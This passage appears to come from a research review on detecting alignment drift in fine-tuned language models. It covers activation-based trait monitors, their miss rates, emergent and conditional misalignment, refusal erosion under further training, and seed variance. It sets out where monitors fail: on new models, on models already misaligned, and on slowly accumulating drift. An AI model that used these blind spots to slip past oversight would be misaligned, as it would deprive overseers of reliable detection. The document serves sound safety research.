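The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with LoRA at rank 16. Each run made two passes over 1,000 examples, and the team saved a checkpoint every ten steps. The monitor's seven traits are honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting human correction), sycophancy and confidence. A checkpoint's score for each trait is its shift along that trait's direction, divided by the size of the original model's average activation.

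The team fitted a regression for each model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven scores. They fitted it on four calibration datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, harmless school mathematics, and a mostly harmless mixture with some compliant answers to harmful requests. They then applied it unchanged to three new datasets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. Four models, three new datasets and three seeds gave 36 runs and 468 checkpoints.

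The actual misalignment rate at each checkpoint came from one answer to each of 72 questions, graded by GPT-4o. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers were misaligned, and 217 checkpoints exceeded that threshold. The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

With only 72 answers, a measured rate of 6% has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the labels near the threshold are unreliable. The monitor still agreed with the labels 98.1% of the time, which would hardly be possible unless most of the tested checkpoints were far from the threshold and therefore easy to classify.

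### Missed and false alarms

The table gives the share of dangerous checkpoints that each metric missed and the share of safe ones it wrongly flagged. The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint gets a higher predicted rate than a randomly chosen safe one. This chance does not depend on the threshold, and guessing would give 50%.

| Metric | Regression | Missed | False alarms | Correct ranking |
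|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait scores | random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 98.9% |
| One persona vector ("evil") | linear | 3.7% | 25.5% | 93.9% |
| Size of the LoRA change, layer by layer | linear | 17.1% | 10.8% | 93.7% |
| Size of the activation shift | random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 95.9% |
| Training loss | random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 76.3% |
| Total size of the LoRA change | random forest | 50.2% | 16.7% | 76.0% |

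The seven trait scores did best, with 4 missed checkpoints and 5 false alarms. All five false alarms came from runs that later crossed the 6% threshold. Measuring the weight change layer by layer worked far better than measuring its total size, as expected if misalignment depends on changes in particular layers.

Checkpoints from one run resemble one another, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be for 468 independent checkpoints. Resampling whole runs gives a 95% interval of 0.4% to 3.6% for the trait scores' missed alarms and 0% to 9.9% for the persona vector's. The two metrics may be equally good at catching danger, but their false-alarm intervals do not overlap (0.4% to 4.4% for the trait scores and 11.8% to 42.0% for the persona vector).

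Much of the trait scores' advantage depends on the random forest, which averages many decision trees and can learn that a trait matters only in combination with others. With a linear regression, the same seven scores missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints, raised false alarms on 21.1% of safe ones and ranked 93.6% of pairs correctly. These results are no better than those from the layer-by-layer weight change. A laboratory that only adds up trait shifts is therefore unlikely to get the accuracy in the first row.

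The table probably understates how useful training loss and the size of a change would be for comparing a compressed run with a full-length one. Each regression covered several datasets, and the same loss can accompany harmful advice in one and correct arithmetic in another. This problem doesn't arise when both runs train on the same data stream. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, which all used one dataset, loss tracked alignment fairly closely.

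### Directions unrelated to values

The trait scores might have beaten the single distances simply because seven numbers carry more information than one. Nghiem and colleagues tested this by replacing the traits with seven unrelated concepts, such as verbosity, formality and humour, and found that directions related to alignment clearly helped. With a random forest, the monitor missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used the unrelated concepts and 43.9% when it used seven random directions.

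However, the trait names are a poor guide to what the scores measure. The honesty score alone missed 2.8% of the dangerous checkpoints, while a set made of harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking missed 29%, including every dangerous checkpoint from Llama. The most useful traits also differed from model to model. A set of scores can therefore detect misalignment well without being a value profile, in which each score should respond to its own trait.

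The calibration data mattered as much as the directions. When the team removed all the harmful-advice datasets from calibration but added one on extreme sports, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous-advice checkpoints. When they removed the sports data too, it missed 68.0%, because three of the four models then had almost no examples of dangerous training to learn from. Rewording the prompts used to build the directions raised the miss rate in the main test from 1.8% to 8.8%, although the new directions ranked checkpoints almost as well.

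### The same questions with harmless answers

The team also used the sports data to test whether the monitor responds to harmful content or to fine-tuning in general. GPT-4o wrote a safety-conscious answer to each prompt, and the team then trained every model on both versions of the data with three seeds, for 24 runs in total.

Harmless training moved Qwen's seven scores 65% as far as dangerous training did, and Llama's 72% as far. Relative to the size of each model's activations, Llama's harmless copies moved further than Mistral's dangerous ones. Yet misaligned answers averaged at most 0.5% after harmless training, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% after dangerous training. Someone who measured only the distance moved, and not its direction, could easily mistake the harmless Llama for a misaligned model.

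The seven scores together separated the two versions better, with 6.2% missed alarms and 0.9% false alarms. Of the six checkpoints the monitor missed, two came from Llama and four from Qwen, which had the mildest misalignment. Those four were half of Qwen's dangerous checkpoints, and at the end of training the monitor flagged only one of Qwen's three runs on reckless answers. All six had measured rates between 6.1% and 8.3%. For a study of subtle drift, the 6.2% miss rate is more informative than the 1.8% in the main test because it comes from cases near the threshold.

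### Changing how the model trains

Compression changes how fast a model drifts, and a monitor calibrated at one speed may fail at another. Nghiem and colleagues ran a similar test by applying the LoRA monitor to fully fine-tuned models, whose drift levels off within 10 steps, compared with about 60 for LoRA. On dangerous data, LoRA and full fine-tuning moved the seven scores in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of at least 0.91.

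The monitor still ranked 93% of pairs correctly, but it missed 21.7% of the dangerous checkpoints because it consistently predicted too little misalignment. Lowering the alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% would have cut the share missed to 8.9%. But the team used the behavioural test results to find that threshold, and a laboratory would have to run such tests on the new kind of run before it could do the same.

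If the compressed schedule changes the relation between activation shifts and behaviour, a monitor calibrated on full-length runs could indicate a difference in sycophancy between the two endpoints when there is none, or miss a real one. Each schedule therefore needs its own calibration, or at least a behavioural check on several of its endpoints.

Even the direction of drift may depend on the method. In experiments on Qwen2.5 models, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that LoRA moved activations towards a misalignment persona, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it. The LoRA result held across five seeds and the full fine-tuning result across four. This conflicts with the close agreement that Nghiem and colleagues found, though the two studies used different directions and training data, which may explain the conflict. Until someone resolves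 it, a laboratory should not switch from full fine-tuning to LoRA to save time.

Changing the LoRA rank can also alter behaviour more than it alters the direction of drift. In a smaller experiment with one seed per setting, raising the rank from 4 to 128 increased the average misalignment rate from 7% to 29%. The drift at each of these ranks still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.89 with the drift at rank 16.

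### Longer runs and other starting points

Harmless drift also accumulates in longer runs. The team trained each model for 626 steps on 5,000 examples, using either risky financial advice or Alpaca's everyday instructions. The Alpaca models stayed below 6% misalignment throughout, but an alarm based only on movement along the main drift axis flagged about 69% of their checkpoints.

A revised alarm used the movement along that axis, the number of steps, and the movement per step. The team also added a long harmless run to the calibration data. The new alarm flagged every dangerous checkpoint, with no false alarms in three models and a false-alarm rate of 2.8% in Gemma. The same kind of classifier did much worse when it used all seven trait scores and the step count, raising false alarms on 95% of Llama's harmless checkpoints.

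Dividing movement by the number of steps works poorly for compressed runs. If the full-length run takes 6,500 steps and the compressed run takes 813, two endpoints with identical activations differ eightfold in movement per step, so the alarm could classify one as dangerous and the other as safe. Dividing by the number of training examples instead would avoid this, since both runs use the same data, but nobody appears to have tested it.

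The monitor never raised an alarm on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, presumably because it measures change from the start of the run and these models had little further to move. Recalibration did not make detection reliable. A company that updates an assistant every week should therefore measure the total shift from the original model. If it restarts the measurement each week, a long series of small changes could pass unnoticed.

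A monitor can fail in a similar way on a new model. One calibrated on the four smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint from the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, but none from Phi-4, which is the same size. When calibrated on the larger Qwen itself, the monitor missed 16.4% of that model's dangerous checkpoints.

### Predicting behaviour and finding what it misses

The comparison scored the metrics against the models' behaviour, so it cannot show that any metric detects a change that behavioural tests miss. If the monitor had detected a hidden disposition in the activations of a model that answered well, its alarm would have counted as false. The monitor's alarms matched a separate 140-question safety test 96.4% of the time, but that test is also behavioural, so an alarm about a disposition that neither test elicits would still count as false.

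The monitor also gave little advance warning. Among the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised its first alarm before the behavioural rate crossed 6% in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four, for a median lead of zero steps. This doesn't rule out activations changing before behaviour, because the regression was trained to predict the current misalignment rate, and even a perfect version would have a lead of zero.

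The comparison leaves out CKA and the other similarity measures, and it doesn't test whether two runs are equivalent. Endpoints with misalignment rates of 10% and 30% are both dangerous, so a monitor that flags both is right each time but doesn't reveal the 20-point gap. The drift was also large, with many runs ending above 20% misalignment. The error rates in the table don't show whether a metric would detect a rise of one or two points in sycophancy.

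### How to measure a detection limit

Chemists face a similar problem when they test blood for traces of a substance. They first measure blanks, samples that contain none of it, because even a blank gives a reading. They then measure samples with a known low dose. *Development of a candidate reference method for the simultaneous quantification of betaine*, which concerns blood serum, uses two standard formulas:

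limit of blank = average of blanks + 1.645 × SD of blanks

limit of detection = limit of blank + 1.645 × SD of low-dose samples

About 5% of blanks exceed the first limit by chance if the readings follow a bell curve. A sample whose true reading equals the second limit falls below the first only 5% of the time. The detection limit is therefore the smallest amount that a laboratory can reliably distinguish from a blank.

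For a language model, the blanks would be full-length runs on the recorded stream that differ only in seed. The low-dose samples would be runs on the same stream with a few sycophantic answers added. Suppose the blanks shift along the sycophancy direction by 1.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the low-dose runs have a standard deviation of 0.25. The limit of blank is then 1.33 and the limit of detection is 1.74. If each extra percentage point of sycophantic answers adds 0.15 to the shift, the smallest detectable rise is (1.74 − 1.0)/0.15, or 4.9 percentage points.

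A behavioural test whose scores vary by 2 points between runs, with or without the dose, would have a detection limit of 6.6 points. The trait direction would be more sensitive, but neither metric could detect a 1.5-point change from a single run. Averaging several runs would lower both limits.

Detecting a dose is also easier than measuring its size. *Verification of quantitative analytical methods in medical laboratories* treats the smallest reliably measurable amount as a separate limit, and the serum study sets it at ten times the standard deviation of the blanks. In the example, that is a shift of 2.0 from the average blank, or about 13 points of sycophancy. A laboratory needs this stricter limit to tell whether a compressed run reproduces the right amount of drift, not just some drift.

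The weekly-updated assistant has a stream of 104,000 conversations. The laboratory could replace 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10% of the answers with flattering ones and train several seeds at each dose. As in the sports experiment, control runs would get new answers to the same prompts that do not flatter, so that the metrics do not just detect a change of author. The laboratory would then compute every metric, including CKA and the weight distances, on the same endpoints.

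### Experiments with graded doses

No published study appears to have measured detection limits for all these metrics on the same planted trait. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's activations into many features, and found a feature that activates on toxic speech from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made GPT-4o misaligned.

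They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with different shares of bad data. The toxic-persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were insecure code or subtly wrong health advice. At that share, the misalignment rate on the behavioural test was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared at a 25% share for health advice and 75% for code.

This is the best evidence that an activation metric can detect a change before a behavioural test does. But the behavioural test had only 44 prompts and a strict grader, so its detection limit was probably high. Wang and colleagues also selected the feature because it was known to control this kind of misalignment, and there might not be a similar known feature for drift in another trait.

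The behavioural limit also depends heavily on the prompts, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On standard questions, the misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the prompt asked for the answer inside a Python template, which resembled the training data, the rate was 22.3% even when only 20% of the data was insecure code. So when an activation metric responds to a dose and a behavioural test does not, the behaviour may still appear on untested prompts.

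The share of bad data is an unreliable measure of dose. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write number lists for a user called Michael. They mixed these with ordinary lists written for other users, keeping the total at 30,000, and trained a second model on the mix. When 30% of the lists came from the German-speaking model, the second model answered in German 58.7% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael. It never did so when the share was 0% or 100%.

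Clarke and colleagues suggest that the ordinary lists provide a contrast, which lets the model connect the trait with the name. Similarly, a smaller share of bad answers could have a larger effect in a stream of mixed conversations. The laboratory therefore has to express each dose as a measured change in behaviour. The smallest doses fall below the routine test's detection limit, so measuring their effect takes far more answers than that test uses.

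In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) set doses in behavioural units. They trained a controller that alters a model's activations as the model writes, measured how strongly each setting brought out a trait, and used the resulting curve to choose settings for target scores of 20, 40, 60 or 80 out of 100. On new questions, the average error was 4.7 to 6.2 points for the targets the controller could reach, which is too coarse for subtle drift. The method would also test the metrics unfairly, because it changes activations directly and leaves the weights alone, so every weight distance would be zero.

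Planting doses by training on data that are too uniform creates a different bias, making activation metrics look more sensitive than they are. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found strong activation traces in models trained on a single theme, and mixing in other text weakened them. The paper recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while the model still learns the intended behaviour. Planting flattery throughout the recorded stream follows this advice, whereas training a separate model on flattery alone would introduce the bias.

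Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured detection limits for changes of any kind. They made 290 altered versions of five models, for example by fine-tuning for 1 to 512 steps or deleting a fraction of the weights. Their most sensitive method sends the model the single letter "x" and compares the probabilities of possible first tokens. It reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of the weights. The deletion had to reach about 6% for a test of algebra questions to detect it reliably, and half for a comparison of sampled text.

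This sensitivity helps little in comparing values. The method could also detect a single step of fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, so it would probably tell apart two full-length runs that differ only in seed. The blanks therefore have to be separately trained runs. If they came from repeatedly testing one unchanged model, as in Chauvin and colleagues' procedure, nearly any metric would seem to have an excellent detection limit.

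The detection limit also depends on the rule for declaring a difference. *CleanScore* (2026), which examines whether models do better on the published version of a test than on fresh versions, planted advantages of known size in simulated audits. With 200 test items, a simple confidence interval detected a ten-point advantage in 96% of audits on mathematics questions. A stricter rule that also allowed for possible bias detected it in 5%. Before comparing the schedules, a laboratory should therefore plant differences of known size and report how often its complete decision rule detects one as large as the equivalence margin.

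## Training both endpoints further to expose hidden differences

All the metrics compared so far measure an endpoint as it stands. Two endpoints with the same scores may still respond differently to later training. A laboratory can test this by giving both the same further training and comparing how much each changes.

For a model that keeps learning, the response to further training matters as much as the scores. The assistant's endpoint after 26 weekly updates is the starting point for week 27. If a compressed run reproduces the sycophancy of week 26 but leaves the model easier to train towards flattery than the full-length run does, it will mispredict sycophancy in week 30. Small differences can also build up. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado report that fine-tuning on a series of harmless tasks compounds the loss of safety.

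### Comparing changes instead of scores

Let v(θ) again be a model's score on one trait, and let U(θ) be the model after a fixed amount of further training. The quantity to compare is the difference between the two changes:

[v(U(θ_C)) − v(θ_C)] − [v(U(θ_F)) − v(θ_F)]

Suppose both endpoints flatter users in 10% of answers. After four more weeks of training, the full-length endpoint does so in 12% and the compressed one in 17%. The rates matched before the extra training, but their increases differ by 5 points.

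Both endpoints need further training on the same data in the same order, with the same learning rate and the same treatment of Adam's running averages, which the laboratory can reset to zero. Pairs of full-length endpoints trained with different seeds need the same further training, because they may also diverge.

Researchers in machine unlearning, who try to remove knowledge from a trained model, already use this design. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares checkpoints from two unlearning methods that have nearly identical accuracy on the removed material. After the same retraining, the checkpoints from one method recovered less of it. *UNO* (2025) compares unlearned image generators with a reference model retrained without the unwanted images. After 50 updates, the unlearned models produced less of the removed material than the reference for handwritten digits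 but more for faces, a difference that their behaviour straight after unlearning did not predict.

### Six branches of one model

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, applied the design to refusal of harmful requests. They took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining and made six branches. They trained each branch on 500 million more tokens from a single source: general web text, web text with a different filter, writing about norms for AI, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

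Every branch then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, some of which taught it to refuse. The further training was DPO on 60,000 pairs of answers that did not target safety. If R_S is the share of harmful requests a branch refuses after supervised fine-tuning and R_P is the share after the further training, its refusal erosion is

E = R_S − R_P.

After supervised fine-tuning, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%, and the two were within about a point of each other on capability and instruction following. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 points in the safety branch. The drops differed by 8.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.9 across three seeds. The safety branch ended with a refusal rate about 7 points higher than the web branch's, though it had started slightly lower.

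Mathematics and the other web text gave no such protection, and the writing about norms gave almost none on average. The educational text helped on some test sets but not consistently. The writing about norms contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text did, so the safety branch probably did not just memorise refusal phrases.

The safety branch kept more refusals after DPO, but this doesn't mean it has better values. It also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier of harmful output showed at most a weak difference between the two branches.

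### How closely the branches matched

Lu and colleagues call the branches matched because tests found no significant difference in refusal between the safety branch and any other. The web branch differed from the safety branch by 1.3 points, with a p-value of 0.069. These figures imply a 90% interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.4 points, so the two branches would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points but fail one with a margin of 2. A joint test of all six branches gave F = 3.3, which for three seeds per branch means a p-value of about 0.04. Refusal therefore already varied a little between branches before DPO. This variation does not explain the later gap between web and safety, because the early difference between them was in the opposite direction.

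The refusal test may also have been too coarse. It took each model's most likely answer and searched the opening for phrases such as "I cannot". Two models that both refuse nearly 90% of requests could still differ greatly in how much more likely they are to refuse than comply. Comparing the probabilities they assign to fixed answers might have revealed this before DPO.

The three seeds cover only the stages from supervised fine-tuning onwards. Each branch had one pretraining run, so the standard deviation of 0.9 doesn't include chance differences between pretraining runs. But chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because a second safety branch, trained on its corpus once instead of 2.3 times, lost similar amounts of refusal.

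### Other training, other orders and smaller doses

The gap also appeared with other kinds of further training and in a second model family, Pythia:

| Model and further training | Refusal lost, web branch | Refusal lost, safety branch | Gap (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, DPO on AI-rated answers | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 ± 0.9 |
| OLMo, DPO on human votes | 9.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 ± 0.4 |
| OLMo, reinforcement learning on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 | 10.8 ± 1.0 |
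| OLMo, reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle | 18.2 | 10.5 | 7.7 ± 3.4 |
| Pythia, DPO on AI-rated answers | 25.3 | 10.5 | 14.8 ± 1.5 |

The reinforcement learning runs rewarded only correct arithmetic. Both branches learned the divisor task about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy, so the safety branch did not keep its refusals by learning less of the task. The Pythia result is weaker evidence of a hidden difference because its branches started further apart, with refusal rates of 84.3% for the web branch and 79.6% for the safety branch.

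Lu and colleagues then trained two branches on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, but in opposite orders. Averaged over the three test sets, DPO lowered refusal by 20.9 points in the branch trained on the safety text last and by 35.9 points in the branch trained on it first, where most of the protection disappeared after the web text followed.

The protection also faded as the last 500 million tokens became a smaller fraction of earlier training. It was 9.1 points when they amounted to 1% (on test sets that still included prompts from the safety corpus), 3.0 points at 0.1% (with a standard deviation of 4.5), and about 0.5 points at 0.0125%. Shrinking the window at the original fork had a similar effect, with a clear gap at 50 million tokens and almost none at 5 million.

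A dataset's share of training tokens is a poor guide to its influence in fine-tuning. A company's six months of conversations would be a tiny share of a modern model's training data, but 100,000 fine-tuning examples were enough to install the refusals in the first place.

### Whether other metrics saw the difference

Lu and colleagues also tried sycophancy, persona and value tests, but none reliably separated the branches. They scored sycophancy from raw answer probabilities, from probabilities in a chat format and from generated answers, and the ranking of the branches changed with the method. The differences on the persona and value tests had no consistent direction.

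The paper does not state whether these tests came before or after DPO. If they came before, they did not detect a difference that further training exposed. If they came after, the branches differed in refusal but showed no reliable difference in the other traits. Neither case provides evidence that a persona or value test could have predicted which branch would lose more refusal.

The internal measurements did no better, though they come from one seed. DPO changed the weights of both branches by about 0.17% of their size per layer, and activations drifted by similar amounts. Projecting activations onto a refusal direction did not cleanly separate the branches. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado give another reason for caution about that direction. They found that most refusals persisted after it was removed from Llama models trained on replayed examples of refusal. Lu and colleagues did not compare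 the branches with CKA or measure the distance between their weights.

### From different data to a different pace

The main branches were trained on different data, not at different speeds, so the experiment shows that matched behaviour can hide a difference, but not that compression causes one. The order test is closer to a test of compression, because reordering data is one way to compress a run. However, it swapped two large blocks of very different text, and the paper does not report the two branches' refusal rates before DPO, so their difference may already have been visible.

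Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about pace in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their output but could still interpret them in a prompt for far longer.

After t steps at learning rate η, the loss of the behaviour tracked ηt, while the loss of the internal representation tracked η²t. Luo and colleagues attribute the loss of the behaviour to the steady part of the gradient and the loss of the representation to accumulated noise, which fits the simplified account of Adam.

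Suppose a compressed run uses four times the learning rate and a quarter of the steps, with the same batch size. Then ηt is unchanged, so the behaviour should match, but η²t is four times as large. The compressed endpoint could have lost much more of the representation while giving similar answers. Larger batches reduce the noise and might prevent this, but Luo and colleagues kept the batch size fixed.

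They also retrained their fine-tuned checkpoints on the full grammar. Earlier and later checkpoints had both almost stopped using the missing rules, but the later ones took longer to start using them again. This result comes from one seed. A small English–French model behaved similarly after fine-tuning on English alone. It recovered French immediately if retraining began early, but much less well once its representation of French had deteriorated. These experiments concern languages and grammar rules, and a disposition such as sycophancy may not follow the same pattern.

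In larger models, the learning rate can also alter what a model retains. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models with a billion parameters each. At the same training loss, higher learning rates weakened the models' general abilities and moved their representations further from the original. Ordinary ability tests detected this difference, so it was not hidden.

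Rofin and colleagues also fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pretraining. Checkpoints taken after the pretraining learning rate had fallen tended to lose more ability, but the evidence that the falling rate caused this is correlational. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models perform better after fine-tuning when the learning rate stays constant during pretraining. If a compressed run ends at a different learning rate from the full-length run, its model might therefore respond differently to further training.

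*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in mathematical skill. More passes over fewer examples, or a higher learning rate, could raise a model's score after supervised fine-tuning but reduce its gains from later reinforcement learning. In one set of Llama models, the score before reinforcement learning explained only 43% of the variation in the score afterwards. Loss on held-out examples ranked the final models better, with a correlation of 0.94 against 0.75 for the earlier score. Matching two runs on held-out loss may therefore remove some hidden differences before any further training, at least for skills.

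### Which further training to use

For the weekly-updated assistant, the most relevant further training is on the company's data from the following weeks. The laboratory could stop both runs after week 22 and train both endpoints on weeks 23 to 26 at the original pace. This would directly test whether the compressed endpoint can replace the full-length one as a starting point.

Four weeks of ordinary conversations may change the models too little to reveal a difference between them, so the laboratory could add a stronger test. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, about 160 steps of DPO on human votes produced a much smaller gap than 469 steps on AI-rated answers. But a very strong test could remove nearly all refusals from both endpoints and hide the difference. If the laboratory saves checkpoints during the test, it doesn't have to guess the right amount of training in advance.

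One such test is to fine-tune both models on harmful data. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained two models to give bad medical answers and found that the one with earlier training in beneficial traits kept more of its alignment. That model already had a better score on those traits before the harmful training (0.607 against 0.406), so the result may reflect this visible gap rather than a hidden difference.

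One stress test can also miss a difference that another finds. In experiments on synthetic data, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied how much of one type of example models saw in pretraining, then gave them the same narrow harmful fine-tuning. On the easiest task, misalignment in other areas stayed between 15% and 18% whatever the mix, but on the hardest task it rose from about 7% to 15%.

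*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) and *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) both describe mixed evidence on whether the effects of deliberate alignment training survive later training. In some studies they persisted through reinforcement learning, and in others they disappeared. A laboratory should therefore specify its further training in advance and claim equivalence only under that kind of training.

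Training both endpoints for too long can erase the behavioural difference it is meant to reveal. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small image classifiers on two tasks in opposite orders, then trained both on the same data. Within 10,000 shared updates, 16 of 20 pairs had accuracies within 0.2 points of each other, though they still disagreed on about 3% of images. In a separate set of five pairs, internal representations still differed after 50,000 updates. The experiments did not include pairs with the same task order and different seeds, so some of the remaining difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

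### What the test costs

Four weeks of updates take 1,000 steps at the original pace. If 6,500 steps take a day and a half, each endpoint needs about five and a half hours, perhaps longer than the compressed run. Reinforcement learning can take far more compute. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, single runs took up to five days, and the whole study used more than a million GPU hours.

The comparison also needs more test answers. It combines four scores instead of two, so if their errors are independent and equally large, reaching the same precision takes twice as many answers per score, or four times as many in total. Asking the same questions before and after the further training usually reduces the number needed. A laboratory can save the test for schedules that have passed the less demanding comparisons, since a compressed run that fails those is unsuitable anyway.

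## How much seeds matter and how many are needed

Two runs of the same schedule rarely get the same score, whether the laboratory tests the endpoints directly or trains them further first. A comparison of schedules therefore needs several runs of each. The number needed depends on how much the score varies between seeds relative to the equivalence margin.

### Why more questions cannot replace more runs

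If a laboratory measures the average sycophancy that a schedule produces and then repeats the whole experiment, the score may differ because the laboratory drew different questions, the models happened to give different answers, or the judge rated similar answers differently. The new seeds may also have produced models that really are more or less sycophantic.

Let R be the number of runs, Q the number of questions, K the number of sampled answers per question and J the number of judge ratings per answer. If these sources act independently and every run answers the same questions, the variance of the average score is

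σ_S²/R + σ_Q²/Q + σ_A²/(RQK) + σ_J²/(RQKJ)

where σ_S, σ_Q, σ_A and σ_J are the standard deviations due to seeds, questions, answers and judge. Giving both schedules the same questions removes most of the second term from the comparison. More questions shrink every term except the first, which only more runs can reduce.

For example, suppose the seed standard deviation is 2 points and every question has a 10% chance of drawing a flattering answer. A single answer then has a standard deviation of 30 points. One run with 225 questions has a standard error of √(2² + 30²/225), or 2.8 points. Asking a hundred times as many questions would lower it only to 2.0, while averaging four runs on the same 225 questions would lower it to 1.4.

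Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the noise from questions and answers across many pairs of models. When both models answered the same questions, the answers usually contributed more noise than the questions did. On a coding test with 164 questions, comparing two models question by question and averaging several answers cut the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. This makes a comparison of two particular endpoints much more precise, but it doesn't show what other seeds would have produced. *SHARD* (2026), which describes a method of safety training, resamples answers from one trained adapter because retraining every model was too expensive, and acknowledges that this does not replace several training seeds.

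"Seed" can also mean different things. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), ten "seeds" are ten sampled answers from an unchanged model. *Signal and Noise* (2025) separates the noise caused by a run's initial weights from the noise caused by data order. It then proposes the variation among the last few checkpoints of one run as a less compute-intensive substitute for both. Those checkpoints share nearly all of their training, so comparing them cannot show whether another seed would have led to a different result.

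Judge noise can look like variation between seeds. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that 44.7% of the variance in judges' scores was between repeated ratings of the same question. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026), a study of tissue images, reports a standard deviation of 0.08 across training seeds. Rerunning only the language-model steps that described and judged the results of one fixed model gave a standard deviation of 0.09, so the apparent seed effect may have been entirely noise from those steps.

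A laboratory can remove test noise from its estimate of seed variance by retesting one endpoint repeatedly and subtracting the variance of those scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points across seeds and 1.5 points across retests of one endpoint, the standard deviation due to seeds alone is √(2.5² − 1.5²), or 2 points.

### How much safety scores vary between seeds

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports an experiment that fine-tuned two small models on two sets of everyday instructions, with five seeds for each combination. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B complied with between 73% and 82% of 440 harmful requests, depending on the seed. A 9-point range among five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. Randomness in sampling the answers could contribute a standard deviation of at most 2 points, and subtracting the variances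 leaves a seed standard deviation of at least 3.3 points. Typical cases varied less.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured seed effects on a much larger scale. They began with 75 one-billion-parameter models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 data collections, using three seeds per collection. They gave every model the same safety training twice, with a different seed each time that changed only the order of the examples. Each of the resulting 150 models answered each of 3,212 harmful requests 20 times, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not.

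The post-training seed accounted for 19% of the variance in the average rate of refusal failures (95% interval 11% to 37%), the pretraining run for 32% and the choice of pretraining data for 49%. The corresponding standard deviations were 2.1, 2.7 and 3.5 percentage points. Sampling of answers contributed only 0.15 points because each model had given more than 64,000 answers, so further sampling would have reduced the variation by almost nothing.

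Four versions of one pretrained model, post-trained with different seeds, failed to refuse between 46.9% and 51.2% of the harmful requests and answered between 56.6% and 64.2% of a set of harmless ones. The judge missed many refusals, so the true failure rates were lower, but it judged all four versions the same way.

Chang and colleagues also compared which requests each model failed to refuse. A model's profile is its list of failure rates, one per request, and they computed the correlation between the profiles of two models. With 20 answers per request, sampling noise would keep even two identical models from correlating perfectly, so the team corrected for it. They split each model's answers into odd-numbered and even-numbered ones and correlated the two halves. If that correlation is h, the reliability of the full profile is

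ρ = 2h/(1 + h).

They then divided the observed correlation between models a and b by √(ρ_a ρ_b). If h is 0.90 for both models, each reliability is 0.947, and an observed correlation of 0.933 becomes 0.985. The correction is safe here because the reliabilities are high. *Measured or Real?* (2026) advises checking that both reliabilities are clearly above zero, then using the upper ends of their confidence intervals in the division to avoid overcorrecting.

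The corrected correlation averaged 0.984 between models that differed only in the post-training seed. It fell to 0.811 between models from different pretraining seeds, and changing the pretraining data as well lowered it only to 0.779. Pretraining therefore largely determined which requests a model would fail to refuse, while the post-training seed changed the overall failure rate by a couple of points. The correlation could stay high despite that change because, like CKA, it is unaffected when all values rise by the same amount.

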